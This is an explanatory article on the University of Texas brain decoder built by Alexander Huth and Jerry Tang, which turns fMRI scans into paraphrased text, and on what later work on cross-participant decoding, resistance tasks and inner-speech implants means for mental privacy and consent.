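# Alexander Huth and Jerry Tang on mental privacy, consent and the misuse of brain decoding

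## What the decoder does and why its makers worried about privacy

Brain decoding means using a recording of someone's brain activity to work out what they were hearing, seeing or thinking. In May 2023 a team at the University of Texas at Austin, led by Alexander Huth and Jerry Tang, published a decoder that turned brain scans into running text without surgery or a fixed list of words to choose from. The team also tested whether anyone could use the system on a person who had not agreed to it. They were concerned about mental privacy, a person's control over whether others can learn what is in their mind.

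Alexander Huth, who ran the laboratory, worked at Austin from 2017 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor of neuroscience and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. Jerry Tang, the paper's first author, was then Huth's doctoral student and is now a postdoctoral fellow with Huth and Maya Henry. The details of the 2023 experiments here come from interviews with the two men, accounts by the university and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and press reports.

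### From scans to sentences

The decoder works on scans from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. Busy neurons need energy, fresh blood flows to them, and the scanner picks up the change. Three people each spent 16 hours in the scanner over 15 sessions, as Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes, listening to stories from programmes such as *The Moth Radio Hour*. (Bird Pinkerton, who interviewed Huth for the podcast *Unexplainable*, puts the number of listeners at seven. Other accounts give three main subjects, and the results below are theirs.)

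In a podcast interview with Stephen Wilson, *Encoding and decoding semantic representations with Alexander Huth*, Huth explained why the lab needed so many hours of data. English has only about 40 speech sounds, so a model of how the brain handles sounds can work with little data. People can express far more ideas than that, and the lab's models of meaning kept improving as it added hours.

The team used these recordings to build an encoding model for each person, which predicts that person's brain response to given words. To turn the words into numbers, the team used GPT-1, a 2018 language model and a forerunner of the one behind ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and to do that well it has to form a numerical summary of the words so far. The encoding model then links those numbers to the activity at each point in the brain. Huth's older models had given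 every word its own fixed numbers and treated the response to a story as the sum of the responses to its words, an assumption he called "obviously blatantly false". Taking the preceding words into account made the predictions much better. The lab tests any such model by checking whether it can predict the response to a story that wasn't used to build it.

An encoding model runs from words to brain activity, and a decoder has to go the other way. One could simply fit the statistics in reverse, with the scan as input and the words as output. Huth told Wilson that this works badly, because the features of language depend on one another and the reversed model predicts them without respecting those links. The team took up a method from Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley, where Huth had trained and where Shinji Nishimoto had reconstructed film clips from brain scans. The method amounts to guessing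 and checking:

1. GPT-1 takes the text decoded so far and supplies words likely to come next, which saves trying every word in English.
2. For each candidate sequence, the encoding model predicts the response this person's brain would show.
3. The program compares each prediction with the recorded scan and ranks the candidates by how well they match.
4. It drops the worst candidates, keeps the best and extends them, and the cycle starts again.

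Huth and Tang call the whole system a semantic decoder. It uses a method called beam search, which keeps many candidate sequences at once, between 20 and 100 by Huth's account. This lets the program recover from a mistake, because a sequence that initially looked second-best can prove the best once later scans come in.

Huth describes the framework as Bayesian, and the formula behind that word is short:

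P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The probability of a sequence of words, given the scan, is proportional to the probability of the scan given those words, multiplied by the probability of the words themselves. The encoding model provides the first factor, and GPT-1 in effect provides the second by limiting which sequences the decoder considers. The decoder's fluent English comes largely from the language model, so a fluent sentence is not evidence that the decoder is accurate.

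### Why the output is a paraphrase

fMRI tracks blood flow, which responds slowly to neural activity. The signal rises and falls over roughly ten seconds after a burst of activity, so more than 20 words can affect a single brain image, according to Tami Freeman (2023) in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*. Huth described the result as "words mashed together", and Scientific American compares it to a long-exposure photograph of a crowded pavement in which no face is recognizable.

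No search method can fully separate words that the scanner has blended like this. The decoder can still track ideas, because a speaker usually takes several seconds to express one. Huth told BBC Science Focus, in *This machine can read your mind*, that "we can see how the idea evolves, even though the exact words get lost".

In the team's favourite demonstration, the subject in the scanner heard a story's narrator say "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She is not ready. She has not even started to learn to drive yet." When the narrator described jumping out at the right moment, the decoder produced "I had to push her out of the car." A woman in the story offered the narrator a lift from her house, which the decoder rendered as "we will take her home now", and the narrator's reply of okay became "she agreed".

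The decoded text keeps the inability to drive, the exit from a car, and the offer and acceptance of a ride, but it confuses who did what. The first-person narrator becomes "she", and a jump becomes a push by somebody else. Huth told reporters that the decoder "doesn't know who is doing what to whom", as Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans* reported, and the researchers could not say why it had trouble with pronouns. It also fails on names of people and places. These are serious gaps for anyone who wants to use decoded text as evidence, since an accusation depends on who did what.

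Other decoded passages contain invented details. One subject heard a story in which the narrator presses their face to a bedroom window, expecting to see eyes but finding only darkness. In the decoded version, the narrator walks up to the window, opens it, stands on tiptoe, peers out and sees nothing. The scene and its outcome are right, but the narrator doesn't stand on tiptoe in the original.

### Half right, with nearly every word wrong

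Huth told Marc Airhart on *I Know What You're Thinking*, a podcast from the university, that the decoder's output is "pretty good" about half the time and goes badly wrong the other half. UT Austin's 2023 press release, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, also says that the text closely matches the intended meaning about half the time. Yet Huth told Wilson that the word error rate was around 94%, which he called "god awful". Science News gives a range of 92 to 94%.

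Both figures can be true because they measure different things. The word error rate is the number of words that must be replaced, deleted or inserted to turn the output into the original, divided by the number of words in the original. For example, the seven-word original "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the output "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" share only the word "yet". Turning the output into the original takes six replacements and three deletions, or nine changes for seven words, which is an error rate of 129%. Most readers would still say that the output conveys the main point of the original.

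A word error rate of 94% is therefore compatible with a decent paraphrase half the time, but equally with gibberish, so the claim that the decoder recovers meaning needs support from other measures. Scientific American reports that the decoder captured meaning more accurately than chance would predict at 72 to 82% of the time points in the stories. That share is higher than Huth's half, probably because beating chance is easier than being pretty good. The well-known examples are weaker evidence because, according to the university's caption, the researchers selected the segments by hand to show typical behaviour. The examples illustrate what kinds of hits and errors occur, but not how often.

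Researchers elsewhere have since tried to decode exact wording with other equipment. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports a system that uses magnetic brain scans and gets 29% of characters wrong on average. The volunteers in that study were typing sentences they had memorised, which is a different task from lying still and listening, so the 29% is not comparable with Huth's 94%.

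### Imagined stories, silent films and stray thoughts

The decoder would have posed little privacy risk if it had worked only on speech that people were hearing, because there are easier ways to find out what someone is listening to. Two further experiments made the risk more serious by showing that the decoder was not limited to heard speech.

In the first, the subjects memorised short stories and silently retold them in the scanner. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) says that there were five stories and that the researchers could tell from the decoder's output which one a subject was imagining. Accuracy was lower than for heard speech but better than chance. Picking one story out of five is easier than producing a good paraphrase from scratch.

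In the second, the subjects watched four short films without sound, most of them from Pixar. Although the decoder had been trained only on spoken stories, its text followed parts of the action. When a dragon's tail knocked a girl over, Pinkerton recounts, the text described a girl who gets "hit on her back" and is then "knocked off". But when something fell out of the sky, the text described a mother bringing out a book. The team compared the output with descriptions of the films written for visually impaired audiences, and Freeman reports that the two were significantly more alike than chance would explain.

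Huth found the films more surprising than the imagined speech. At the press briefing he suggested that the decoder was reaching something "deeper than language". The most successful speech implants pick up the commands that the brain sends to the mouth, as Huth explained to Shelly Brisbin in *‘Science fiction into science fact’* (2023), so their signal comes from an attempt to speak. Huth and Tang's decoder instead picks up meaning, whether the person is listening, watching or imagining. It also doesn't depend on one small region of the brain. According to the NIH account, activity in either the prefrontal region or a region further back, where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, was enough on its own to reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain.

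Huth told Brisbin that a person must be "very deliberately, actively sort of thinking a sentence" before the system can read it out. That description fits the imagined stories better than the films. In Michigan Public's *A decoder that uses brain scans to know what you mean* (2023), Huth says that nobody told the viewers to describe what they saw, "and yet what we got was this kind of language description". The safer reading is that people need to be attending to something but need not deliberately put it into words.

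The 2023 work did not show that anyone could decode stray thoughts, such as a subject's thoughts about lunch while listening to a story. Huth told Pinkerton that the decoder picks up the story but misses incidental thoughts, and that it was unclear whether picking them up was even possible. Testing this would be awkward because researchers have a text to compare with the output for a heard story, a rehearsed story or a film, but not for a passing thought. Huth asked the bioethicist Nita Farahany whether he should try to decode such thoughts at all, half expecting her to tell him to stop. She told him to go ahead, arguing that ethicists and lawyers cannot design safeguards without knowing what is possible.

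Two years later, Huth qualified his position. Max Kozlov (2025), a journalist at *Nature*, reported Huth's view that neither his decoder nor a newer one by another researcher, Horikawa, can discern private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said. Brian Doctrow, writing for the NIH's neurological institute, describes a study that has already decoded some private inner speech using electrodes implanted in the brain, and that also demonstrated ways to prevent it. The implants required surgery, and the result does not show that fMRI could do the same.

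### "We can look inside my brain"

Huth had a personal reason to care about privacy, since he was one of the three main subjects. By Airhart's account, he had given about 20 hours of his own neural data, meaning recordings of activity in the brain or nervous system and anything computed from them. In May 2020, while the pandemic kept the university closed, Tang showed him an early decoding of the driver's licence passage. It was barely grammatical, but it contained "twenty" and "license", both from the original. Huth was thrilled. Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* reports that he then thought, "Oh my god. We can look inside my brain."

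He first pictured coercion, with thought police, forced interrogations and people strapped into machines against their will. He also wondered whether the public would think the lab had created something terrible. The Columbian reports that he and his team also recognised fears that similar technology might one day be used to detect lies or extract memories, but notes that the decoder so far cannot scan memories.

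Partly for this reason, Huth is careful about what he calls the work. When Wilson suggested that he was "reading minds", Huth answered, "We try to avoid that term". He told Pinkerton that the phrase is vague, and he prefers "decoding", by which he means taking brain responses and working out which words or story produced them. "Mind reading" suggests access to everything in a person's head, including the stray thoughts that the decoder misses, and someone who believed this might trust a garbled transcript. Tang similarly warned BBC Science Focus that harm could come from misunderstanding the technology as well as from misusing it. The press has mostly ignored Huth's preference, and the university's own podcast episode was titled *I Know What You're Thinking*.

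The early fears exceeded what the decoder could do. It failed on people it had no training data for and on subjects who deliberately thought about something else. But Huth and Tang did not know that when the first good results came in. They began testing in late 2021, and they first wanted to know whether a decoder trained on one person's brain would work on another's.

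## Whether a decoder trained on one person works on another

The 2023 decoder produced unintelligible text when the team tried it on people who had given it no training data, according to UT Austin. Huth told Airhart on the university's podcast that the decoder "doesn't work at all" on a new person, then added that there was something "statistically detectable" in the output even though "qualitatively, it's garbage".

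"Statistically detectable" presumably means that the decoded text resembled the real story slightly more than random text would, but not enough for a reader to learn anything from it. So a little of the link between brain activity and meaning carried over from one person to another, and a better way of matching two brains might recover more.

The team counted the failure as a safeguard for consent. If a decoder works only on the person who trained it, anyone who wants to decode a particular person must first get many hours of training data from that person. Huth said this takes up to 15 hours of lying perfectly still and paying attention to stories, and that the results get much worse if the person moves, stops listening or falls asleep. Such data is hard to get from an unwilling prisoner. In its list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), the university said that training could not be skipped.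 The NIH account went further and said that a decoder could work only for the person on whom it was trained.

That was a fact about one method, though, and Huth and Tang went on to change the method.

### Matching brains by what they respond to

Human brains contain much the same specialised regions, but the exact layout differs from person to person. An fMRI scan divides the brain into voxels, small cubes that measure 2.6 millimetres a side in Huth and Tang's recordings. A voxel that responds to words about family in one person might sit where another person's brain responds to words about places. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) says that lining up brains by their anatomy is not enough for decoding meaning, and that decoders typically need functional alignment as well. Functional alignment maps one person's brain responses onto another's using stimuli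 that both have heard or seen.

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, a conference paper from that August, used functional alignment to attempt cross-participant decoding, which means using a decoder trained on some people to decode another person. They call the people who supply the training data reference participants, and the person to be decoded the goal participant. The procedure has four steps:

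1. The reference participants listen to 10 hours of stories, and the team trains a semantic decoder on each of them in the usual way.
2. The goal participant and the reference participants all hear the same stories, or watch the same silent films, for about 70 minutes.
3. The team fits a converter, a model that predicts the activity of each voxel in a reference brain from the activity of many voxels in the goal participant's brain.
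4. The goal participant hears a new story. The converter turns the resulting scan into an estimate of what the reference participant's scan would have looked like, and the reference decoder turns that estimate into text.

The converter is a linear model, so its prediction for one reference voxel is just a weighted sum:

r(t) ≈ w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + w₃g₃(t) + …

Here r(t) is the activity of the reference voxel at time t, each g(t) is the activity of one of the goal participant's voxels at the same time, and the weights w come from the shared stories or films. The formula doesn't include words, so a film without speech can serve as well as a story, as long as both people followed the same one second by second. Tang and Huth adapted the approach from earlier work on transferring vision decoders, some of it by Yukiyasu Kamitani of Kyoto University. They also combined the predictions of two reference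 decoders to reduce the effect of either reference brain's quirks.

*Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) reports moving the final stage of a visual decoder from one person to another. Performance collapsed without alignment, and aligning the two people's data restored much of it.

### What 60% of the score means

The 2024 study had three participants, and Tang and Huth decoded each one's brain activity using decoders trained on the other two. They scored the output with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and reported how many standard deviations the scores were above chance. For comparison, they also trained a decoder for each person on 10 hours of that person's own data.

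| Decoder | Data from the person decoded | Standard deviations above chance | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on that person | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 | 100% |
| Transferred, aligned with stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 | 60% |
| Transferred, aligned with films | 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 | 54% |

With 70 minutes of the goal participant's time instead of 10 hours (about 12%), a transferred decoder got more than half of the score. Transferred decoders also outperformed decoders trained only on the goal participant when both used the same amount of that person's data, for story samples of about 8 to 128 minutes and film samples of about 8 to 64 minutes.

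The 60% is the ratio of two distances from chance, each measured in standard deviations, which here describe how widely the scores of chance text vary. It is not a share of words, sentences or ideas, so it doesn't mean that the transferred decoder is right 60% as often or reveals 60% as much. The garbage from 2023 also scored above chance, so we can't tell from a score of this kind whether the text is of any use to a reader.

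Samples of the decoded text are better evidence on that point. Tang and Huth published a fuller version of the study in *Current Biology* in February 2025, and Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from it. The speaker in the test story is a waitress at an ice cream parlour who wants to be somewhere else but doesn't know where. A decoder aligned with film data produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by something about having to take orders and not liking them. That is not garbage, but it is only one example, and in the 2024 paper Tang and Huth describe the transferred output as less precise and less consistent than that of a decoder trained on the person. Live Science calls the ordinary decoders "slightly more accurate", which understates a gap like the one between 15.3 and 8.3.

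Another reason for caution about the 2024 scores is that every goal participant had also spent at least 10 hours in the scanner, because the comparison decoder required it. The study imitated a short visit by using only part of each person's data. These participants were practised at lying still and following a story, and a frightened first-timer might produce much worse data for a converter.

### A decoder for people who have lost words

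Huth and Tang wanted to help people with aphasia, not to weaken a safeguard. Aphasia makes it hard to turn thoughts into words and often hard to understand speech. It affects about a million people in the United States, according to *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025). The original decoder suited them poorly because a patient would have had to sit through the long training and understand the podcasts, Huth told The Daily Texan. With silent films, patients no longer had to understand podcasts, and the converter shortened the training.

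The 2025 study tested only neurologically healthy people, but when the researchers simulated the brain damage found in aphasia, the decoder could still produce text that followed the story. Tang, Millanski and colleagues then scanned two stroke survivors for *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (2025). One had mild to moderate aphasia that mainly affected speaking, and the other had severe trouble with both speaking and understanding. Each watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories, and the team transferred decoders to them from three healthy people. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and new stories. These four hours are well above the one hour reported in headlines, but only a quarter of what the first subjects gave. The group's 2026 preprint, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, reports decoded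 text for things that participants with aphasia imagined, heard or saw.

The medical aim conflicts with the 2023 safeguard. Requiring 16 hours of attentive listening makes a decoder hard to use on a prisoner, but nearly as hard to use on a stroke patient. Any change that removes this requirement to help patients would also make the decoder easier to use in an interrogation.

### How much a new person has to give

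The amount of data needed from a new person is still falling. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, built encoding models for new people instead of decoding text from them. They multiplied the reference participants' encoding model, β, by a converter, γ, that predicts the new person's responses from the reference participants' responses. The product, βγ, is an encoding model for the new person, who has supplied only the data for γ.

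Tang and Huth used these models to map which concepts each part of the brain responds to, treating each of four participants in turn as the newcomer. With 24 minutes of story data, the newcomer's map showed most of the detail in a map made from five hours of that person's own data. Twenty minutes of silent film gave a somewhat rougher map. For each voxel, they also compared the 20 words, out of 10,470, that each model predicted would excite it most. The overlap between the lists could exceed 10%, or about two words in 20, which is low but well above the 0.19% expected by chance.

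The semantic decoder relies on an encoding model of this sort to score its guesses, so better encoding models for newcomers should improve the decoding of newcomers, even though a map is not itself a transcript. The finding with the most bearing on privacy is that the models improved without any extra data from the newcomer. They got better when the researchers added hours from each reference participant, and again when they added reference participants, although most of that second gain came from going from one to two.

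Other groups have found that recording one person for many hours helps more than recording more people. Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, used recordings from Huth's laboratory of eight people listening to stories. Their decoder ranked about 2,000 passages by how well each fitted a scan. It placed the right passage in the top ten 27% of the time for the three people with 13.5 hours of training data, and 6% of the time for those with about four hours. Accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours. Training one decoder on all eight people did not improve accuracy, and for some people it reduced it.

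Jalouzot and colleagues pooled people who had each given hours of data, which is a different problem from moving a finished decoder to someone who has given very little, so their result supports the old safeguard less than it first seems to. The hours of data can also come from a volunteer. Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026), in *LibriBrain100*, recorded one person for about 80 hours with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and another 32 people for about 40 minutes each. Their task was to identify words from a list of 50, far short of decoding running text. They recorded one person for so long because earlier work had shown that performance depends more on hours per person than on total hours. But they also found that fine-tuning a pre-trained model, or adjusting it with a little data from each new person, could make up for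 much of the shortage of data from those people. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *MEG-XL*, had already matched the word-decoding performance of older methods with about one hour of a person's labelled data instead of 50. de Zuazo, Verbeni and colleagues (2026), in *MEG-to-MEG Transfer Learning and Cross-Task Speech/Silence Detection with Limited Data*, managed with five minutes of data from each of 18 people after training on 50 hours from one, though their system only distinguished speech from silence.

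Some researchers say they can decode pictures without any earlier data from the person being scanned. In *ZEBRA* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues reconstructed what people were looking at from fMRI scans this way, and on several measures did about as well as models tuned to the individual. Three months later, *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026), which also concerns pictures rather than language, still described this kind of generalisation as "largely unsolved".

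*CHORUS* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) bears more directly on consent. It used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to identify which of 200 pictures a person was viewing. For a person whose recordings the system had not seen before, it picked the right picture 28% of the time, rising to 78% after calibration. The calibration used only the recordings being decoded, without labels showing which picture went with each, so the person never sat through a separate training session. The program did need the 200 candidate pictures, and nobody has such a list for a person's thoughts. With a consumer-grade EEG headset, the figure was 20%.

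EEG studies conflict on whether it helps more to recruit more people or to record each one for longer. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) reports that, for most models, longer recordings add very little once enough people have taken part. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) found no clear benefit from adding people. The two studies used different data and tasks, and neither tried to decode language, so they are weak evidence about what Huth and Tang's system will need.

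### Agreeing to watch a film

Airhart reports that the 2025 version of Huth and Tang's system still works only with people who willingly take part in the training, and that they can still spoil the results later by thinking about something else. The FAQ's 2023 answer that training cannot be skipped is still literally true, but it was reassuring because training took 15 hours. It now takes about an hour, roughly the length of one of the first subjects' 15 sessions. The NIH's statement that a decoder could only work for the person who trained it is out of date.

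The kind of data has changed as well as the quantity. Someone who spends 16 hours listening to stories in a scanner can guess that the laboratory is studying language, but someone who watches Pixar shorts for an hour could reasonably believe that the scans concern vision. In the 2024 paper, Tang and Huth noted that the new method still requires the goal participant's cooperation, but warned that using one kind of stimulus for alignment and another for training can "obscure the relationship" between the data people give and what others can decode from that data. They wanted the public to know what brain data can be used for, and they called for new legal protections.

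Scans made years ago may also be decodable, because a converter needs the reference participants to have watched the same film as the goal participant, but not at the same time. In principle, a laboratory could take an old scan of someone watching a film, recruit volunteers to watch that film and listen to 10 hours of stories, and then decode other scans of the original person. Large collections of film-viewing data exist, and *The Pictorial Cortex* mentions a study that used 177 people from one of them. None of the studies described here tried this with language, and the result might be poor. A change of scanner would not necessarily prevent it, since Tang and Huth have aligned responses across three different machines at their own centre.

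Informed consent normally depends on telling people what their data can show. A consent form could accurately state that participants will watch an hour of short films while their brain activity is measured, yet omit the language decoder. Even a form that mentioned the decoder could only describe what it could do when the person signed. But the same hour of scans may reveal more each time a laboratory adds another reference participant.

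## Whether a person can block decoding, and how far the scanner protects them

Huth and Tang also tested whether people can stop a decoder that already works on them. This protection matters more now that training can take about an hour instead of 16. While a new story played through headphones, each subject lay in the scanner and did a resistance task, a mental exercise meant to stop the decoder from recovering the story. In some runs the subject repeatedly added seven to a number. In others the subject named and pictured animals, or silently told a different story.

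The decoded text no longer followed the story. Huth described it to Airhart as "garbled, just mostly gone", and Cottier's *Can AI Read Your Mind?* quotes him as saying that it "turned to gobbledygook". He told Scientific American that the researchers "couldn't decode anything about" the competing thoughts either.

In the earlier experiment, the same decoders picked up stories that subjects imagined, but they did not pick up the story that subjects silently told during the resistance task. The likely reason, inferred from how the decoder works, is that the earlier subjects had only one story in mind, while subjects in the resistance task had two at once. The decoder looks for a single sequence of words to account for the whole brain signal, and a blend of two stories may match neither.

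Accounts differ on how well the arithmetic worked. Yee's *Researchers use fMRI to create a 'noninvasive language decoder'* reports that Tang said at the May 2023 press conference that animals and alternative stories "especially" had sabotaged the decoder. According to the UT Austin FAQ, the same two tasks thwarted it "easily and completely", and the NIH account doesn't mention arithmetic. But Cottier and Pinkerton, who both interviewed Huth, say that arithmetic worked. It probably weakened the decoding less than the other tasks did. Adding sevens involves a few number words and may leave a person some attention for the story, whereas thinking about animals or another story fills the mind with other meanings. None of these accounts gives a score for any task.

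### Changing one's mind in the scanner

Person-specific training protected people who had never agreed to take part. Resistance protects people who agreed and then changed their minds, and perhaps also people who were pressured into the training. They can resist without equipment or anyone's permission. Huth told Cottier that the person "does ultimately have control over what is coming out". The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects experts' reactions to new research, published a similar view from Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University. He noted that people could appear to cooperate while doing another task in their heads, and thought it "virtually impossible" to gain secret access to a mind with this decoder.

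According to MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person's thoughts into words* (2023), the team ran its privacy tests with surveillance and interrogation in mind. The tests provide little evidence about those situations. The study had only three main subjects, a limit that Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh raised in the same set of comments. One of them was Huth, and the training scans came from members of the laboratory. These people understood the decoder, resisted because the experiment called for it, and had nothing to fear if they failed.

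There is therefore no evidence of how well resistance would work in an interrogation, and we can only reason about it. A frightened or exhausted prisoner could hardly keep naming animals for hours, and an interrogator would need only the moments when they lapsed. Garbled text might also reveal that the prisoner was resisting, if the decoder had worked the day before. A threat that got someone into the scanner could then make them stop resisting. Someone who listens because of a threat is cooperating without consenting, and their scans would look much like those of a willing participant.

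The tasks in the experiment hid a story that an interrogator would already know from having played it. An interrogator would want the answer to a question, and a question can bring its answer to mind before the person starts naming animals. Whether the tasks would hide such a brief thought is unknown, although the decoder's failure to pick up stray thoughts suggests that the answer would be hard to read even without them.

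People also have to know when to resist. Pinkerton describes experiments by Dawn Song and collaborators on people who played video games while wearing EEG devices. The games flashed numbers too briefly for the players to notice, and the researchers looked for the brain signal that accompanies recognition. They worked out personal details such as PINs. The method detects recognition and doesn't produce text, so it doesn't test Huth and Tang's system, but it shows how a hidden prompt could get around a defence that depends on deliberate effort.

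The tasks also cannot protect scans that already exist, such as those of someone who listened willingly in 2020. Cross-participant decoding may make more of these old scans readable. Even a scan from someone who successfully resisted might be decoded later, because it may contain traces of both the story they heard and the one they told silently, and a future program might separate them.

Huth never presented the barriers as permanent. Pinkerton mentioned two of them together, that a decoder must be trained for each brain and that people can block it with their thoughts, and then played a recording of Huth saying, "That's definitely not a fundamental limitation, right?" Huth added that "maybe that'll still be necessary", which fits training better than resistance, so he may have been thinking mainly of training. Tang was clearer about resistance. Freeman reported that, after describing at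 the press briefing how subjects had sabotaged the decoder, Tang said "this could all change as technology gets better".

Huth and Tang have since weakened the first of the two barriers with their cross-participant decoding of 2024 and 2025. According to the university, resistance still works against the newer system.

### A machine that weighs 20 tons

The scanner is a third, unintended barrier. Huth told Airhart that it costs about $3 million and weighs 20 tons, and that people "have to come to a special place and lay inside". Movement spoils the scans, so a person who cannot keep up a mental task could fidget instead. The University of Sydney's *How close are we to reading minds* (2023) explains that this is another reason the method needs cooperation.

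An fMRI scanner is too large and expensive to use secretly or on large numbers of people. Its size and cost protect a single prisoner much less, because many hospitals own a scanner and a government could buy one. Goebel was confident that the need for a scanner would keep fMRI decoders limited to laboratory research with a few subjects, and he expected the dangers to come from brain implants.

Huth and Tang, however, were already trying to do without the scanner. They hoped to use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures a similar blood signal by shining light into the head from a cap. Huth called it "exactly the same kind of signal that fMRI is measuring" and told UT Austin that their decoding approach should work with fNIRS, though at lower resolution.

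They tested the idea without an fNIRS device, by blurring fMRI recordings to the resolution of a research-grade headset and running the decoder on them. Blurring averages each point in an image with those around it, which removes fine detail but keeps broad patterns. Freeman reports that performance fell "but not to zero", and Huth told Scientific American that the result "doesn't get that much worse". This makes sense if the brain spreads meaning over wide areas, as the team's success in decoding from single regions also suggests.

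The simulation probably overstates how well a real headset would work, because it imitates only the loss of resolution. With a real headset, hair blocks some of the light, blood flow in the scalp adds a misleading signal, the light reaches only the outer part of the brain, and the cap shifts on the head.

According to Scientific American, a few months after the paper several expensive research headsets approached the resolution the decoder needs, while cheaper consumer headsets fell far short. Huth thought an affordable wearable device would likely be good enough someday, and he was working with scientists at Washington University to develop one. The aim was medical, since patients can't use a room-sized machine at home. But employers could also hand out a wearable device designed for stroke patients, so success would remove the main barrier to everyday use.

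Better language models might make up for a poorer signal. Cottier points out that the decoder used GPT-1, which newer models had superseded three times by 2023, and suggests that GPT-4 might get the same accuracy from fNIRS data. But Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist at the Vision Institute in Paris, told MIT Technology Review that the program "makes up sentences from vague information" about their general subject. With a blurrier signal and a more capable language model, more of each sentence would come from the model. The text might read better without being more accurate, which is a separate danger if an employer or a police officer reads it.

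### A lock inside the device

Researchers working with brain implants have tried building protection into the device, rather than relying on people to resist decoding minute by minute. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had lost clear speech or all speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Each had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. Such implants normally decode attempted speech, in which the person tries to move the mouth. The team wanted to know whether they could also pick up inner speech, words a person only imagines saying.

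Imagined words produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted words, and three implant users could produce sentences on a screen by imagining them. The error rate was 14% to 33% with a vocabulary of 50 words. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it was 26% to 54%, well below the roughly 94% of Huth and Tang's decoder. The comparison favours the implant, because its users were imagining set sentences and the system aims at exact words.

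The finding that bears most on privacy came from a counting task. Two participants looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted those of one kind, such as green circles. Nobody told them to count in words. The researchers ran the brain recordings through a decoder that could output only numbers. Because it would produce numbers whatever the participants were thinking, the test was whether the numbers rose during each trial. They tended to rise during counting, but not when the researchers analysed imagined sentences in the same way. With an ordinary large vocabulary, the decoder still produced some number words during counting, about 0.45 per trial for one participant and 2 for the other, compared with almost none for imagined sentences.

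Counting is similar to the arithmetic that Huth and Tang's subjects used to resist decoding. In their scanner, the arithmetic hid the story and was not itself decoded, but the implant study's decoder picked up the counting. Whether a resistance task is safe therefore depends on which signals the decoder reads, and someone who learned to block one system might reveal their thoughts to another.

Free thought was much harder to decode. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation or a favourite food, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers declined to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these matched what the participants had thought. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT who was not involved in the study, told The New York Times (2025) that the output was "mostly garbage", and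 doubted that much spontaneous thought takes the form of sentences.

The team tried two protections. For implants meant to decode attempted speech, they trained the program on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. It then no longer decoded inner speech but decoded attempted speech about as well as before, although the researchers tested this only on stored recordings. For people who prefer to use inner speech because trying to speak is tiring, the team kept the decoder off until the user imagined saying a keyword, "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which was unlikely to come up by accident. In live tests with one participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, the program detected whether she had imagined the keyword with 98.75% accuracy, consistent with one mistake in 80 tries.

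A keyword has an advantage over naming animals because privacy is the default, and users make an effort only when they want to be heard. Its weakness is that the lock is software. The electrodes keep recording while the decoder is off, and whoever controls the device could remove the lock or run another decoder on the stored signals. Cohen Marcus Lionel Brown, a bioethicist at the University of Wollongong, told The New York Times that the approach would give patients more power over what they share "if implemented faithfully". The keyword protects well against a careless design but does little against a hostile operator, the person Huth first feared, whereas someone in a scanner at least controls their own resistance.

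The idea would be hard to apply to Huth and Tang's system. Each fMRI image blends about 20 words, so a decoder could not easily detect one exact phrase. An unusual imagined scene might work instead, but that is speculation.

### Signals that carry an intention to speak

The implant may have another advantage because of where in the brain it records. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that decoders of meaning are easier to use for surveillance than decoders of attempted speech. In their account, a thought begins as a pattern of concepts spread widely over the brain, passes through stages that select words and sounds, and ends as commands to the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx. A person who speaks English and Chinese has much the same concept of a woman in both languages, but needs different mouth movements to say the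 word in each.

The commands at the end of this chain usually mean that the person is trying to speak, which Sankaran and Chiong call communicative intent. Concepts at the start of the chain are active whenever someone listens, watches a film or thinks privately, so decoding them doesn't show that the person is trying to speak. Sankaran and Chiong stress that signals of meaning are "not necessarily communicative", but this doesn't mean that all of them are private.

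Huth and Tang's results fit this argument well, since a decoder trained on heard stories also described silent films. The resistance experiment qualifies the argument a little, because people could keep the story out of the decoded text by choosing what to attend to. But it is much harder to control whether you think about something than whether you say it.

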